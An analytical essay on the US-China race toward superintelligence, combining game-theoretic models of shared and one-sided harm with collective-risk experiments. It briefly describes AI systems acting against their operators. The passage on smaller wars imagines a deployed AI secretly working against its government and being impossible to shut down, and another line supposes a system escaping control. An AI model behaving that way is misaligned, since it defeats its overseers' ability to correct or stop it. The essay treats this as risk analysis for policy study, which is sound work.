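The same danger can unite or divide rivals, depending on what they believe about each other. Suppose officials in Washington and Beijing each see a one-in-twenty chance that their own laboratories will lose control of a superintelligence, and a one-in-three chance that the other country's will. Both governments would accept that loss of control is a catastrophe for everyone, but each could conclude that the safest course was to build the system first, because it would see its rival's project as the greater threat. They could not both be right about whose laboratories were safer, and racing would make the laboratories in both countries more dangerous.

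In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control and use AGI built by an American company. This doubt could reassure Beijing by making an American attack seem less likely, or alarm it by making an accident seem more likely. Mueller also thinks China could choose to follow closely behind the United States and copy its advances, in which case sabotaging American projects would be against its interests. Loss of control remains a shared problem only if governments agree both that the danger exists and that neither can trust its own laboratories to avoid it.

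Terrorism could set states against each other, rather than draw them together, if the attackers used a model from a rival country. Some companies release *open-weight* models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. If terrorists used a Chinese open-weight model to design a pathogen and released it in the United States, Americans might blame China for allowing the model's release. The reverse could happen with an American model. The accused government could reply that it had not intended the attack and that its own people were in danger too, but this would be less convincing if it had armed similar groups in the past. Fearon expects some attacks to come from groups with ambiguous links to states. Investigators might then be unable to tell whether a government was negligent or complicit.

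Even if both governments accepted that open release was dangerous, a limit on it might not affect them equally. The country whose companies relied more on open-weight models to win customers abroad would lose more. Its rival could then gain a commercial advantage by making a sincere safety argument, and the country that lost more might notice only the advantage.

A change in beliefs can also turn a one-sided danger into a shared one. For example, a government that wants a decisive advantage may come to expect that it would lose control of the AI system.

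### Would a rival's victory be the worst catastrophe?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. *Against racing to AGI* quotes his claim that in a race with China "the free world's very survival will be at stake". That year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI.

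The best argument for this position is that an AGI able to do almost any work would speed up research and production, and the country that controlled it would soon have far better technology and weapons than any other. An authoritarian government with that advantage could end free elections abroad as well as at home, and AI surveillance could make its rule permanent. AI that improved itself could turn a lead of a few months into one that other countries could never close.

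A state can have reason to race to build superintelligence despite the risk of losing control of it, if its rival is going to build it anyway and the rival's rule seems as bad as extinction. Joining the race may then increase the risk only slightly while greatly reducing the chance of living under the rival. Chinese officials who feared American domination could make the same argument for China to race, which is why a sincere fear of defeat on both sides is so hard to resolve through negotiation.

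*Against racing to AGI* argues that a state cannot be certain its rival will race whatever happens, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. It does not say what a state should do if it did have that certainty. In 2025, it judged that no real race to AGI was under way. Its evidence was that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries, both of which can change quickly.

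Fearon rejects an earlier step in the argument, the claim that AGI would let one nuclear power conquer another. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite safe from invasion. The United States has not been able to stop North Korea's weapons programme despite having a much larger arsenal. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more.

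To escape this situation, a state with AGI would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. An attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles, then carry out thousands of steps that it could never test under real conditions. The defender could make this harder by using decoys and isolating its command systems more strictly from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb from being smuggled into a city or carried into a port by an underwater drone. Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, appears to be partly a response to American missile defences.

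Fearon's argument is strongest for countries such as the United States and China, which have nuclear weapons and the means to protect them. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and he accepts that AGI could help a state take territory from them, or take territory that a nuclear opponent does not consider vital. Countermeasures also take time, and rushing to restore a weakened deterrent could be dangerous. Fearon sets aside the possibility that AGI could control the minds of enemy commanders. People who expect a superintelligence to find methods that no human has imagined will not accept that exclusion, and no evidence available now could settle the matter.

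A lead in AI may also be too small to matter. Suppose that AI advances through 30 levels of capability. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but perhaps not one only slightly behind. Several things could keep the gap narrow:

- *Diminishing returns*: each further advance may require much more data and computing power, which makes it easier to catch up than to pull ahead.
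- *Copying*: rivals can train their own systems on the outputs of a leading model.
- *Theft*: the paper places AI companies at the second or third of five security levels, where only the fifth would withstand a determined operation by a powerful state.
- *Production*: new designs do not become weapons until factories make them in large numbers, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

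Self-improving AI could overcome some of these limits, especially if each system found more efficient ways to train the next. But the paper argues, as Katzke and Futerman do about a sudden leap, that the developers would then be more likely to lose control of the system, and with it their advantage. Initial success would not make the winner safe either, because a later system might escape or someone might misuse it, and the advantage might not last.

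The paper acknowledges that none of these points is conclusive. One of them is that a rival might prevent a decisive advantage by sabotaging or bombing the leader's data centres, but that could itself start a war. If Fearon and the paper are right, governments should fear losing the race less and the shared dangers of racing more. This would make agreement easier, but only if leaders on both sides were persuaded. A government that still expected the winner to take everything could see its rival's calm as a trick or an opportunity.

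### How one catastrophe can set off another

Terrorism, war and loss of control can each make the others more likely. Kempkey and colleagues ask whether smaller conflicts could start this process by making great-power war, catastrophic terrorism and loss of control more dangerous as AI improves. They count civil wars, proxy wars, wars that involve at most one great power, and fighting by non-state groups as smaller conflicts. They judge the direction of each effect but not its size, and assume in every case that smaller states and armed groups will gain access to highly capable AI.

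For great-power war, Kempkey and colleagues multiply four quantities: how often smaller conflicts occur, how often great powers join on opposing sides, how often this leads towards direct fighting, and how often attempts to calm the situation fail. The Cold War is an obvious difficulty for their concern that smaller conflicts could lead to great-power war, because none of its dozens of proxy wars led to direct war between the superpowers. They argue that the danger was high and that leaders managed it, helped by direct communication and hours to make decisions. They cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms from American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984. These alarms show that mistakes were common, but not that proxy wars had brought the superpowers close to fighting.

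AI could remove some of the conditions that have helped leaders avoid war. Chinese vessels already confront Philippine ones near Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea, and the United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines. If an autonomous boat there misidentified a target and sank a ship, China and the United States would share an interest in treating the incident as an accident. But if a forged video suggested that the attack was deliberate, it could become a test of whether the United States would defend its ally. AI could also help prevent such a crisis by improving early warning and communication. Kempkey and colleagues think AI is somewhat likely to increase the risk of great-power war by this route, but that the increase may be small.

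Smaller wars could also increase the danger from terrorism by giving people practical experience they cannot get from a chatbot. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. Journalists later reported that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn about drones. Since the attacks had increased before those reports appeared, the training may explain little of the rise. So far, people have gained skill with weapons in this way rather than expertise in advanced AI.

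The link to loss of control is the most speculative of the three. A government losing a war might deploy an AI system it did not fully trust. If it was short of officials, it might also let the system take over intelligence or administrative work. Outsiders might not notice that the system was acting against its operators, or might mistake its actions for ordinary fighting. Even if they understood the problem, they might have no safe way to reach the computers and shut them down. But commanders might avoid unpredictable systems because mistakes in war do so much harm.

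Great powers could therefore share the danger from a smaller war while arming opposite sides in it, and they may also learn from the fighting. Kempkey and colleagues report that a Ukrainian AI system identifies about 12,000 Russian targets a week from drone footage, and that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea exchange lessons from the battlefield. A ban on testing AI weapons in other countries' wars would reduce a risk to all the great powers, but each would lose a way to find out which weapons work.

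## Game-theoretic models of shared and one-sided harm

Two governments can agree that an AI race would endanger them both and still take part in it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how bad a shared disaster must be before a government does better by holding back. It can also show how that threshold changes when the loser of the race suffers a harm that the winner escapes.

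### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Two equally capable states each choose whether to race to build a superintelligence or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 to a state and losing is worth 0. If both pause, each gets 0.5. If either races, there is a 15% chance of a disaster that costs both states C, so C = 1 means a disaster as bad as victory is good. If no disaster happens, a state that races alone always wins, while two racers each have an even chance. One state can then expect the following:

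| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| Race | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If a state's rival pauses, racing is better than pausing only when 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, which means C must be below about 2.3. Below that level the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each state races whatever the other does. Above it, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses, so mutual pause is stable.

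But mutual racing is stable too. Both entries in the right-hand column contain −0.15C, because a state that pauses while its rival races still suffers any disaster the rival causes. A worse disaster turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but racing is still better by 0.425 when the rival races, however large C is.

In a trust dilemma, a state's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. Game theorists call a choice *risk-dominant* if it does better when the rival is equally likely to race or pause. Racing is risk-dominant until C passes about 5.2. When C is 10, a state should pause if it sees at least a 27% chance that its rival will.

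Now suppose that the loser of a race also suffers a loss, D, that the winner escapes, such as foreign domination. A state that pauses while its rival races counts as a loser.

| Loss that falls only on the loser (D) | Racing is risk-dominant until C passes | If C is 10, chance of a rival's pause that justifies pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 27% |
| 1 | 8.0 | 43% |
| 5 | 19.3 | 69% |
| 10 | 33.5 | 80% |

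The harm from defeat, D, does not affect the 2.3 threshold, because a state faces no risk of defeat when its rival pauses. If the rival races, joining the race replaces certain defeat with an even chance of it, so the advantage of racing over pausing is 0.425 × (1 + D), compared with 0.425 when D is zero. One-sided harm therefore makes states race out of fear, even when neither would gain by breaking a mutual pause.

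The same harm also makes an agreement more valuable. If C is 10, each state gains about 1.6 from a mutual pause rather than a mutual race when D is 0, and 3.7 when D is 5. Neither knows in advance which of them will lose, so both have more to gain from avoiding the race. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that fear of an adversary's decisive advantage is as much a reason to cooperate as to race. But each state also needs more confidence in the other before it will cooperate.

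Whether a government pauses depends on who bears the loss as well as on how severe the disaster would be. A government that thinks defeat is as bad as the disaster (D = C) would pause only if it were more than about 74% sure of its rival's restraint, however severe the disaster. Telling it that the disaster would be even worse would not persuade it to pause if it judged defeat to be worse by the same amount.

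### When two racers are more dangerous than one

The example assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. This is realistic if the first uncontrolled system is enough to ruin everyone and a second project adds little to the risk. It is less realistic if each project might fail separately, or if competition makes both developers hurry.

Suppose that one racer creates a 15% risk and two racers create a 25% risk. A state can then make itself safer by pausing even if its rival doesn't. If there is no one-sided loss, pausing becomes the better response to a racing rival once C exceeds 3.75, so mutual racing is no longer stable. If the one-sided loss, D, is 5, this happens only once C exceeds 27.5. Shared harm can therefore do more than create a trust dilemma, but a large one-sided loss weakens its effect.

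If the risk rises much faster, the game may become *chicken*, in which each state wants to race only if the other gives way. This would happen if two racers created a 40% risk, C was 2 and D was 0. Racing alone would be worth 0.55, slightly more than a mutual pause. If the other state raced, racing would be worth −0.5 and giving way −0.3. Both states would want to avoid a mutual race, and each would try to convince the other that it would never stop.

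Governments that see little danger could instead be in *deadlock*, in which both prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause. They might believe, for example, that a pause would deny them medicines and economic growth to protect against a disaster they do not expect. Verification would not help, because neither government would want the agreement.

### Enmity, information and the state that is behind

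In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early formal model of an AI race. Teams in the model give up safety to gain speed. How much they give up depends on their abilities, their enmity towards each other and what they know about each other's progress. The model treats a disaster as no worse than complete subordination to the winner, so the prospect of shared harm does little to restrain a team that fears defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that its own model, unlike the 2016 one, allows the cost of a disaster to exceed the value of winning.

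Knowing more about a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but have more reason to take risks when they discover they are close. A treaty that requires states to reveal their capabilities could therefore reassure them or, if they are close, show them that the race is still winnable.

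Emery-Xu et al. also found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more *decisive*, meaning that a small lead in performance brings a much larger chance of victory. Decisiveness is separate from the size of the prize. Two states might value victory equally in two races but cut more corners in the one where a slight improvement could determine the winner.

A state that is behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up, according to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe. In the model, two states gradually learn more about a technology, and each must decide whether to use it before learning how to make it safe. The weaker state waits if the two are only moderately hostile or if it is far behind. But if they are very hostile and it is fairly close, it risks using an unsafe version. In that case, catching up lowers the shared risk,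 because the weaker state no longer has to sacrifice safety to have a chance.

In the model, making a technology safer may also encourage states to use the riskiest versions they had been avoiding, which cancels some or all of the benefit. In the worked example, reducing the risk from 15% to 5% would raise the threshold at which mutual pause becomes stable from C = 2.3 to C = 9. A disaster that did each state harm of C = 5 would therefore restrain them at the higher risk but not at the lower one. The lower risk might still leave everyone safer overall, but it would remove a reason to cooperate.

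### Two arguments that restraint can be stable

Katzke and Futerman base their trust dilemma on the dangers of war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home. If the chances of surviving each were independent, a state with an 80% chance of surviving each would have about a 51% chance of surviving all three.

War is a danger because a rival might think a limited attack on data centres less risky than waiting for a superintelligence that could defeat it. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no foreign race to win. The project might stay secret, but this is unlikely if it needs enormous data centres. Or rivals might expect to win themselves, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety. Good security against spies would not solve the problem, since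 a rival that could not steal the technology would have more reason to attack.

The argument therefore depends on more than loss of control. In the worked example, if the dangers of war and of a seizure of power at home cut the value of a safe win from 1 to 0.6, mutual pause would be stable once C passed about 0.07 instead of 2.3.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with a table of payoffs. If the table is read in the order that fits their argument, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will. They therefore think verification could work without being perfect. But the numbers are illustrative, and someone who believed a lone racer would get 12 could use the same table to show a prisoner's dilemma.

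The paper also gives an example in which racing is rational. The United States is about to develop superintelligence, and American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of it. They believe that if they stop, there is a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If they consider those outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead. To reverse their decision, an agreement would only need to reduce the chance of Chinese superintelligence to below 10%.

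The RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) makes fewer assumptions about what a race would be like. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and a faster, riskier one. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, c.

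The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is less than (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from accelerating alone. If c is greater, they are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. In this model too, the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so it cannot make restraint the best reply to acceleration.

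The model assumes that even the country that comes second gains something from AGI. If that country instead suffered a one-sided harm, with a payoff B of −10 rather than 2, the gain from accelerating alone would rise from 2.4 to 6, and restraint would be stable only if the shared cost were more than twice as large.

In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and each round brings ordinary returns from improvements in AI. If countries value these returns and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, they can sustain restraint by threatening that if either accelerates, both will accelerate from then on. The threat works only if mutual restraint brings better returns in the meantime than a mutual race, and if each country can detect the other's acceleration. It becomes weaker when AGI seems close, because there may be few rounds left to punish cheating.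 Governments might therefore find restraint easiest to maintain while the danger still seems remote, though they also have the least reason to negotiate then.

### A model of a moratorium on superintelligence

Roussel and colleagues give the most detailed account of how large the shared harm would have to be. Their preprint, dated May 2026, has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Readers can check the algebra, so the affiliation matters more for judging the choice of assumptions.

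Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose whether to race or pause. Four quantities describe their situation:

- The *capability gap* (Δ) measures the frontrunner's lead and is zero when the states are level.
- The *winner's advantage* (W) runs from 0 to 1. A safe winner gets 1 and a safe loser gets 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1.
- The *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence* (C) falls on both states and has no upper limit.
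- *Technological uncertainty* (σ) determines how reliably the more capable state wins. A small σ makes even a slight lead almost decisive.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. In one, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Such surveys record opinions about a technology that does not exist yet, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they involve serious uncertainty.

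If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when the states are level. A state is more likely to win if it races while its rival pauses. For two level states with σ at 0.1, the one that races alone wins about 82% of the time.

The appendix derives two thresholds for each state. Let L be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. Pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses if:

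C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1

Pausing is the better reply to a rival that races if:

C ≥ (0.85W ÷ 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1

Both thresholds rise with the winner's advantage and with a state's chance of losing. Depending on where the two states stand in relation to them, there are four possible "worlds":

- In *Safe Harmony*, the cost of a catastrophe is so high that both states pause.
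- In *Preemption*, both race, even if they know that the race could ruin them. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
- In *Trust*, they face a trust dilemma.
- In *Subversion*, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

When two states are level, the formulas give the thresholds below. The first three rows use the settings from Roussel and colleagues' charts. The last row uses a value of W beyond the paper's limit and makes defeat worth −5, as in the worked example with D = 5.

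| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Mutual pause is stable from | Mutual racing stops being stable at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C ≈ 1.6 | C ≈ 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C ≈ 0.8 | C ≈ 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C ≈ 0.8 | C ≈ 5.9 |
| 6 | 0.1 | C ≈ 14.5 | C ≈ 58 |

In this model, unlike the worked example, a large enough shared harm can end the race even if the states do not trust each other at all, because the risk depends on how careful the winner is. A state that pauses while its rival races makes both states safer, since it still has about an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins there is no catastrophe.

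The last row shows how much the paper's results depend on limiting the loser's loss. The shared harm, C, can be any size, but a safe loser can do no worse than receive nothing. If governments regard foreign domination as far worse than that, C must be several times larger to have the same effect. The paper can show that a sufficiently bad catastrophe would justify a pause, but not how a government would compare that catastrophe with defeat.

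Suppose one state has a lead, with Δ at 0.2, σ at 0.1 and W at 1. The frontrunner then wins about 88% of the time when both states make the same choice. It will pause whatever the laggard does once C passes about 1.4, but the laggard will not pause with it until C passes about 3.6. Between these values the states are in Subversion. The leading government may sincerely call for a pause and be refused, because the laggard would probably lose a careful race. Above 3.6, both states pause and mutual racing isn't stable, whereas two level states could still be stuck in a race until C reached 8.9.

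The model is an imperfect guide to a real moratorium. "Pausing" in the model does not stop superintelligence, because one state still builds it safely and wins. If W is 1, two evenly matched states that agree to pause each accept a 50% chance of complete defeat. A real moratorium would spare both that defeat while it lasted, but it would also delay any benefits. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the equations one state always succeeds, so σ actually measures how often luck overcomes a lead.

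The assumed 15% is both the risk a racer accepts and the speed it gains by accepting it. Reducing it to 5% would therefore make racing safer but less useful. For level states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, mutual pause would then become stable at about 2.9 instead of 1.6. This change is smaller than in the worked example, where a lone racer wins however little risk it takes.

### A race that has already begun

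Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that greater shared harm would not slow a race to AGI. Each state in Tan's model decides when to deploy a system that might cause a disaster. The first to succeed takes almost all the gains, while a disaster ruins both states. Because the harm from a disaster is included in the payoffs of both the leader and the follower, it cancels out when a state compares the two positions. The severity of the disaster therefore does not affect how early the states deploy.

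Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which states deploy AI even though they expect to lose by doing so. This region grows as the disaster gets worse, because a worse disaster lowers the expected value of deployment without changing the fear of coming second. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters would not serve as warnings, because they would leave the winner's prize intact.

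This seems to contradict Abraham and colleagues, who found that a large enough shared harm makes restraint stable. According to Tan, the countries in their model are deciding whether to start a race, while the states in Tan's model already expect their rivals to accelerate. The worked example shows how both results can be true. C determines whether restraint is the better choice when the rival pauses (left-hand column), but it cancels out when the rival races (right-hand column). Shared harm can therefore help prevent a race between states that expect restraint, but it may do nothing to stop one once they expect each other to race.

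The cancellation depends on assuming that one state's restraint does not make a disaster less likely. That assumption fails if two racers are more dangerous than one, or if the careful state might win. Tan also assumes a nearly winner-takes-all race, which the critics of decisive advantage dispute.

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs directly. One is to make developers liable for twice the cost that a disaster would impose on either player, so that each counts the harm to both. The other is to share the prize, so that coming second is less frightening. Between states, sharing looks more practical than liability, because no court could make a great power pay and nobody could collect damages after an extinction. Sharing would also address the one-sided harm, which keeps Tan's race going. But the loser would have to trust a winner with overwhelming power to keep its promise to share.

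Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach almost the opposite conclusion about severity. They model two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, and think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each company's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a steady rate. There is no risk while the more capable company stays at or below the level society can handle. The further it goes above that level, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits.

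When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the companies *pace* themselves, keeping close to the safety threshold. At intermediate risk, they may do either, depending on what they expect of each other. Suppose that advancing together at full speed would raise both companies' profits by 10% a year, and that safety improves half as fast as capability could. If both companies start at the safety threshold, they would both do better by pacing than by racing forever once the risk from racing was equivalent to more than about 5% a year.

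Restraint can work in Fudenberg and Koh's model for two reasons that are missing from Tan's. Risk depends on whichever company is ahead, so the leader can keep it from growing by stopping. And a company that falls behind earns less but survives, so it can pause and rely on its rival's fear of disaster. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader may wait while the follower catches up. A company might accept this, but a government that expected to use its lead for protection would find it much harder to accept.

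Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can hide its progress until it deploys a system, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also models firms in a race, and finds that when the risk of disaster is high, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms cannot monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition in which each waits for the others to give up first, and all of them may carry on for longer than any would like.

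### How far the models apply to real states

Most of these models treat a state as one decision-maker with consistent goals. Roussel and colleagues point out that American leaders also compete in elections, which may reward decisions that harm the country later. A leader may also gain personally from victory. In the worked example, if a president expected to control the superintelligence and valued winning at 2 instead of 1, mutual pause would not be stable until C reached 8, because the president would have more reason to risk the same harm to the country.

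Adding states makes trust harder to achieve. Suppose five states could each build superintelligence, and each is 90% likely to keep a promise to pause. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five will keep it is only 59%. In the worked example, that would justify pausing for a state that needed 27% confidence, but not for one that needed 69%. The comparison is rough because a race between five states would have different payoffs. Still, Roussel and colleagues also expect a moratorium to be less stable with more competitors.

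Governments act on the harm they perceive, and two governments may perceive it differently. If one believes C is 10 and the other believes it is 1, the second will race whatever its rival does, because its estimate is below 2.3. The first would prefer mutual restraint, but once it understands its rival's view it will race as well. The more sceptical government therefore decides the outcome, and growing alarm in one government may not prevent a race if the other doesn't share it. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived costs have been rising, but most of their evidence comes from researchers, opinion polls and Western governments. Abraham and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that both countries see the same risks and rewards.

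Both papers discuss the need for inspections, but neither includes them in its equations. The worked example can show what inspections would have to achieve. Suppose that C is 10 and that a state thinks its rival is equally likely to pause or race. If D is 0, the state needs to be only 27% confident that its rival will pause, so it can pause without any inspection. If D is 5, it needs to be 69% confident. An inspection that caught a racing rival 60% of the time and gave no false alarms would be just good enough, because a clean report would raise the state's confidence from 50% to 71%. If D is 10, the state needs to be 80% confident. That inspection would no longer be sufficient, but one that caught a racing rival 80% of the time would raise confidence to 83%. States would therefore have to reveal more to each other before either could safely pause when the harm is more one-sided.

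## Laboratory experiments and crisis games

A model can show that holding back is a government's best choice, but people do not always make that choice. Economists have studied how people behave by asking groups to pay to prevent a loss that every member would bear. Policy researchers have run crisis games, in which officials and analysts play the leaders of a country facing an AI disaster.

### Paying to prevent a shared loss

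*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced an experiment that many researchers have since adapted. Players in groups of six started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, which had to reach €120 by the end, an average of €20 per player. If it did, the players kept whatever they had not paid in, and the researchers spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing everything they had left, depending on the group.

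The table compares the amount a player could expect to take home if everyone paid €20 with the amount if nobody paid.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at 10% are not surprising, because a group that cared only about money did better by accepting the risk. The result at 90% is more worrying, because half the groups failed even though the players knew the odds and paying made everyone five times better off on average.

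The 90% game is a trust dilemma with six players. Paying €20 is worthwhile if the others pay enough, but a player who pays €20 in a group that fails keeps only €2 on average. Players may also hold back, hoping that others will make up the difference. A severe shared harm therefore gave these groups a good reason to cooperate but did not ensure that they did. This fits the models in which mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and it suggests that people may fail to reach the better outcome even when nobody would gain from the worse one.

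### Promises and unequal players

Two rival states would probably talk to each other and would not start from equal positions. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, tested both conditions with 240 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. They kept the €120 target and set the chance of loss at 50%. A computer made the payments in the first three rounds, so every group began its seven rounds of free choice with €36 in the fund.

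In the equal groups, the computer had taken €6 from each player. In the unequal groups, it had taken €12 from each of three "poor" players and nothing from the three "rich" ones. Some groups could also make non-binding pledges about how much they would pay, once before their first free choice and once after the seventh round.

| Groups | Reached the target without pledges | Reached the target with pledges |
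|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Pledges appear to have helped the unequal groups most, but with only ten groups in each version, the difference could be partly due to chance. Five of the ten equal groups succeeded without pledges, compared with one of the groups that faced the same risk in the original experiment. The €36 head start may explain some of this improvement, because it made paying the rest a slightly better bet than giving up. An agreement between states might similarly be easier to complete once both have sacrificed something for it.

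Players largely kept their promises. In the last three rounds, the unequal groups pledged an average of €32.60 and paid €31.80. But everyone could see what each player had paid after every round, so the experiment shows that promises can work when any breach is immediately visible. Governments that promised to slow their AI projects would not be able to see inside each other's laboratories in this way.

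The rich players' behaviour mattered too. In the first round of free choice, they paid an average of €3.17 in the unequal groups that eventually succeeded and €2.06 in those that failed. Tavoni and colleagues found that the poor would not make up for rich players who contributed little. Afterwards, 90% of the poor but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should pay more. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the 90% game with starting sums from €20 to €60, also found that players divided the burden unfairly.

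The rich and poor players in the experiment are comparable to a state that leads in AI and one that is behind. The state that is behind might ask the leader to stop first because the leader is closer to the danger, while the leader might think it had earned its position. Both could sincerely want to prevent the same catastrophe and still disagree about what a fair sacrifice would be. The comparison is imperfect because a state that gave up its lead might become vulnerable to the other, whereas a rich player who paid more in the experiment did not become vulnerable to the poor ones.

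In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups also did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen, even if the players came from different cultures. Communication encouraged cooperative players to keep contributing when the group had fallen behind, but it did not change the behaviour of committed free riders. The paper concludes that climate negotiators may achieve more by building on existing goodwill than by trying to persuade sceptics. This is less encouraging for AI, because most of the leading developers are in two countries. Cooperative players in a large group can sometimes make up for one who refuses to contribute, but neither the United States nor China could make up for the other's refusal to restrain its developers.

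### A threshold that nobody can locate

The players in these experiments knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe, but nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before people lose control of it. This difference could matter more than the size of the stakes.

Suppose the chance of loss is 90% but the target is equally likely to be anywhere between €60 and €180. The average is still €120. If each player pays €20, the fund has an even chance of being large enough. A player who then pays €2 less reduces that chance by less than two percentage points and has 10% more money to keep. The saving is worth more to that player than the lost safety, and the other players have the same incentive. If all six act on it, they end up paying about €12 each, which gives the group roughly a 12% chance of success. The group would do best if each player paid about €24, for a 69% chance.

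With a known target of €120, a player who pays €2 less than the necessary €20 causes the whole group to fail, which makes the promise to pay credible. In the example, if the target were certain to be between €115 and €125, each player would still want to pay enough for the group to reach €125. This would no longer be true if the range were more than about €17 wide.

Uncertainty about the size of the danger has much less effect. If the chance of loss were equally likely to be 80% or 100%, the average would still be 90%, and a player who thought only about the average would make the same choice as before.

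Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found the same pattern in experiments on climate negotiations. In 2012, they reported that groups usually avoided a catastrophe when they knew where the threshold was, even if they did not know how much damage crossing it would do. When the location of the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. In 2014, they showed that behaviour changes sharply at a certain level of uncertainty about the threshold. Players often cooperate below that level and almost always fail above it.

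For AI, this means that a purely shared harm might not be enough to produce an agreement. The developer benefits immediately from making a system slightly more capable, while the added risk is small, uncertain and spread across the world. Each government could accept that some level of capability ahead would be fatal and still judge that the next step will probably not reach it. Better evidence about when control is likely to fail could change this calculation a great deal, provided both sides believed it, while better estimates of the harm from losing control would change it little.

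AI differs from the experiment in that developers do not have to choose a final level of capability in advance, which could make cooperation easier. They can test each new system and, unless a race prevents it, stop if they find something dangerous.

### What happens when one player can gain

In all these experiments, the players win or lose together. The experiments can therefore test whether shared harm is enough to make people cooperate, but not how people would behave if a catastrophe might leave one of them in charge.

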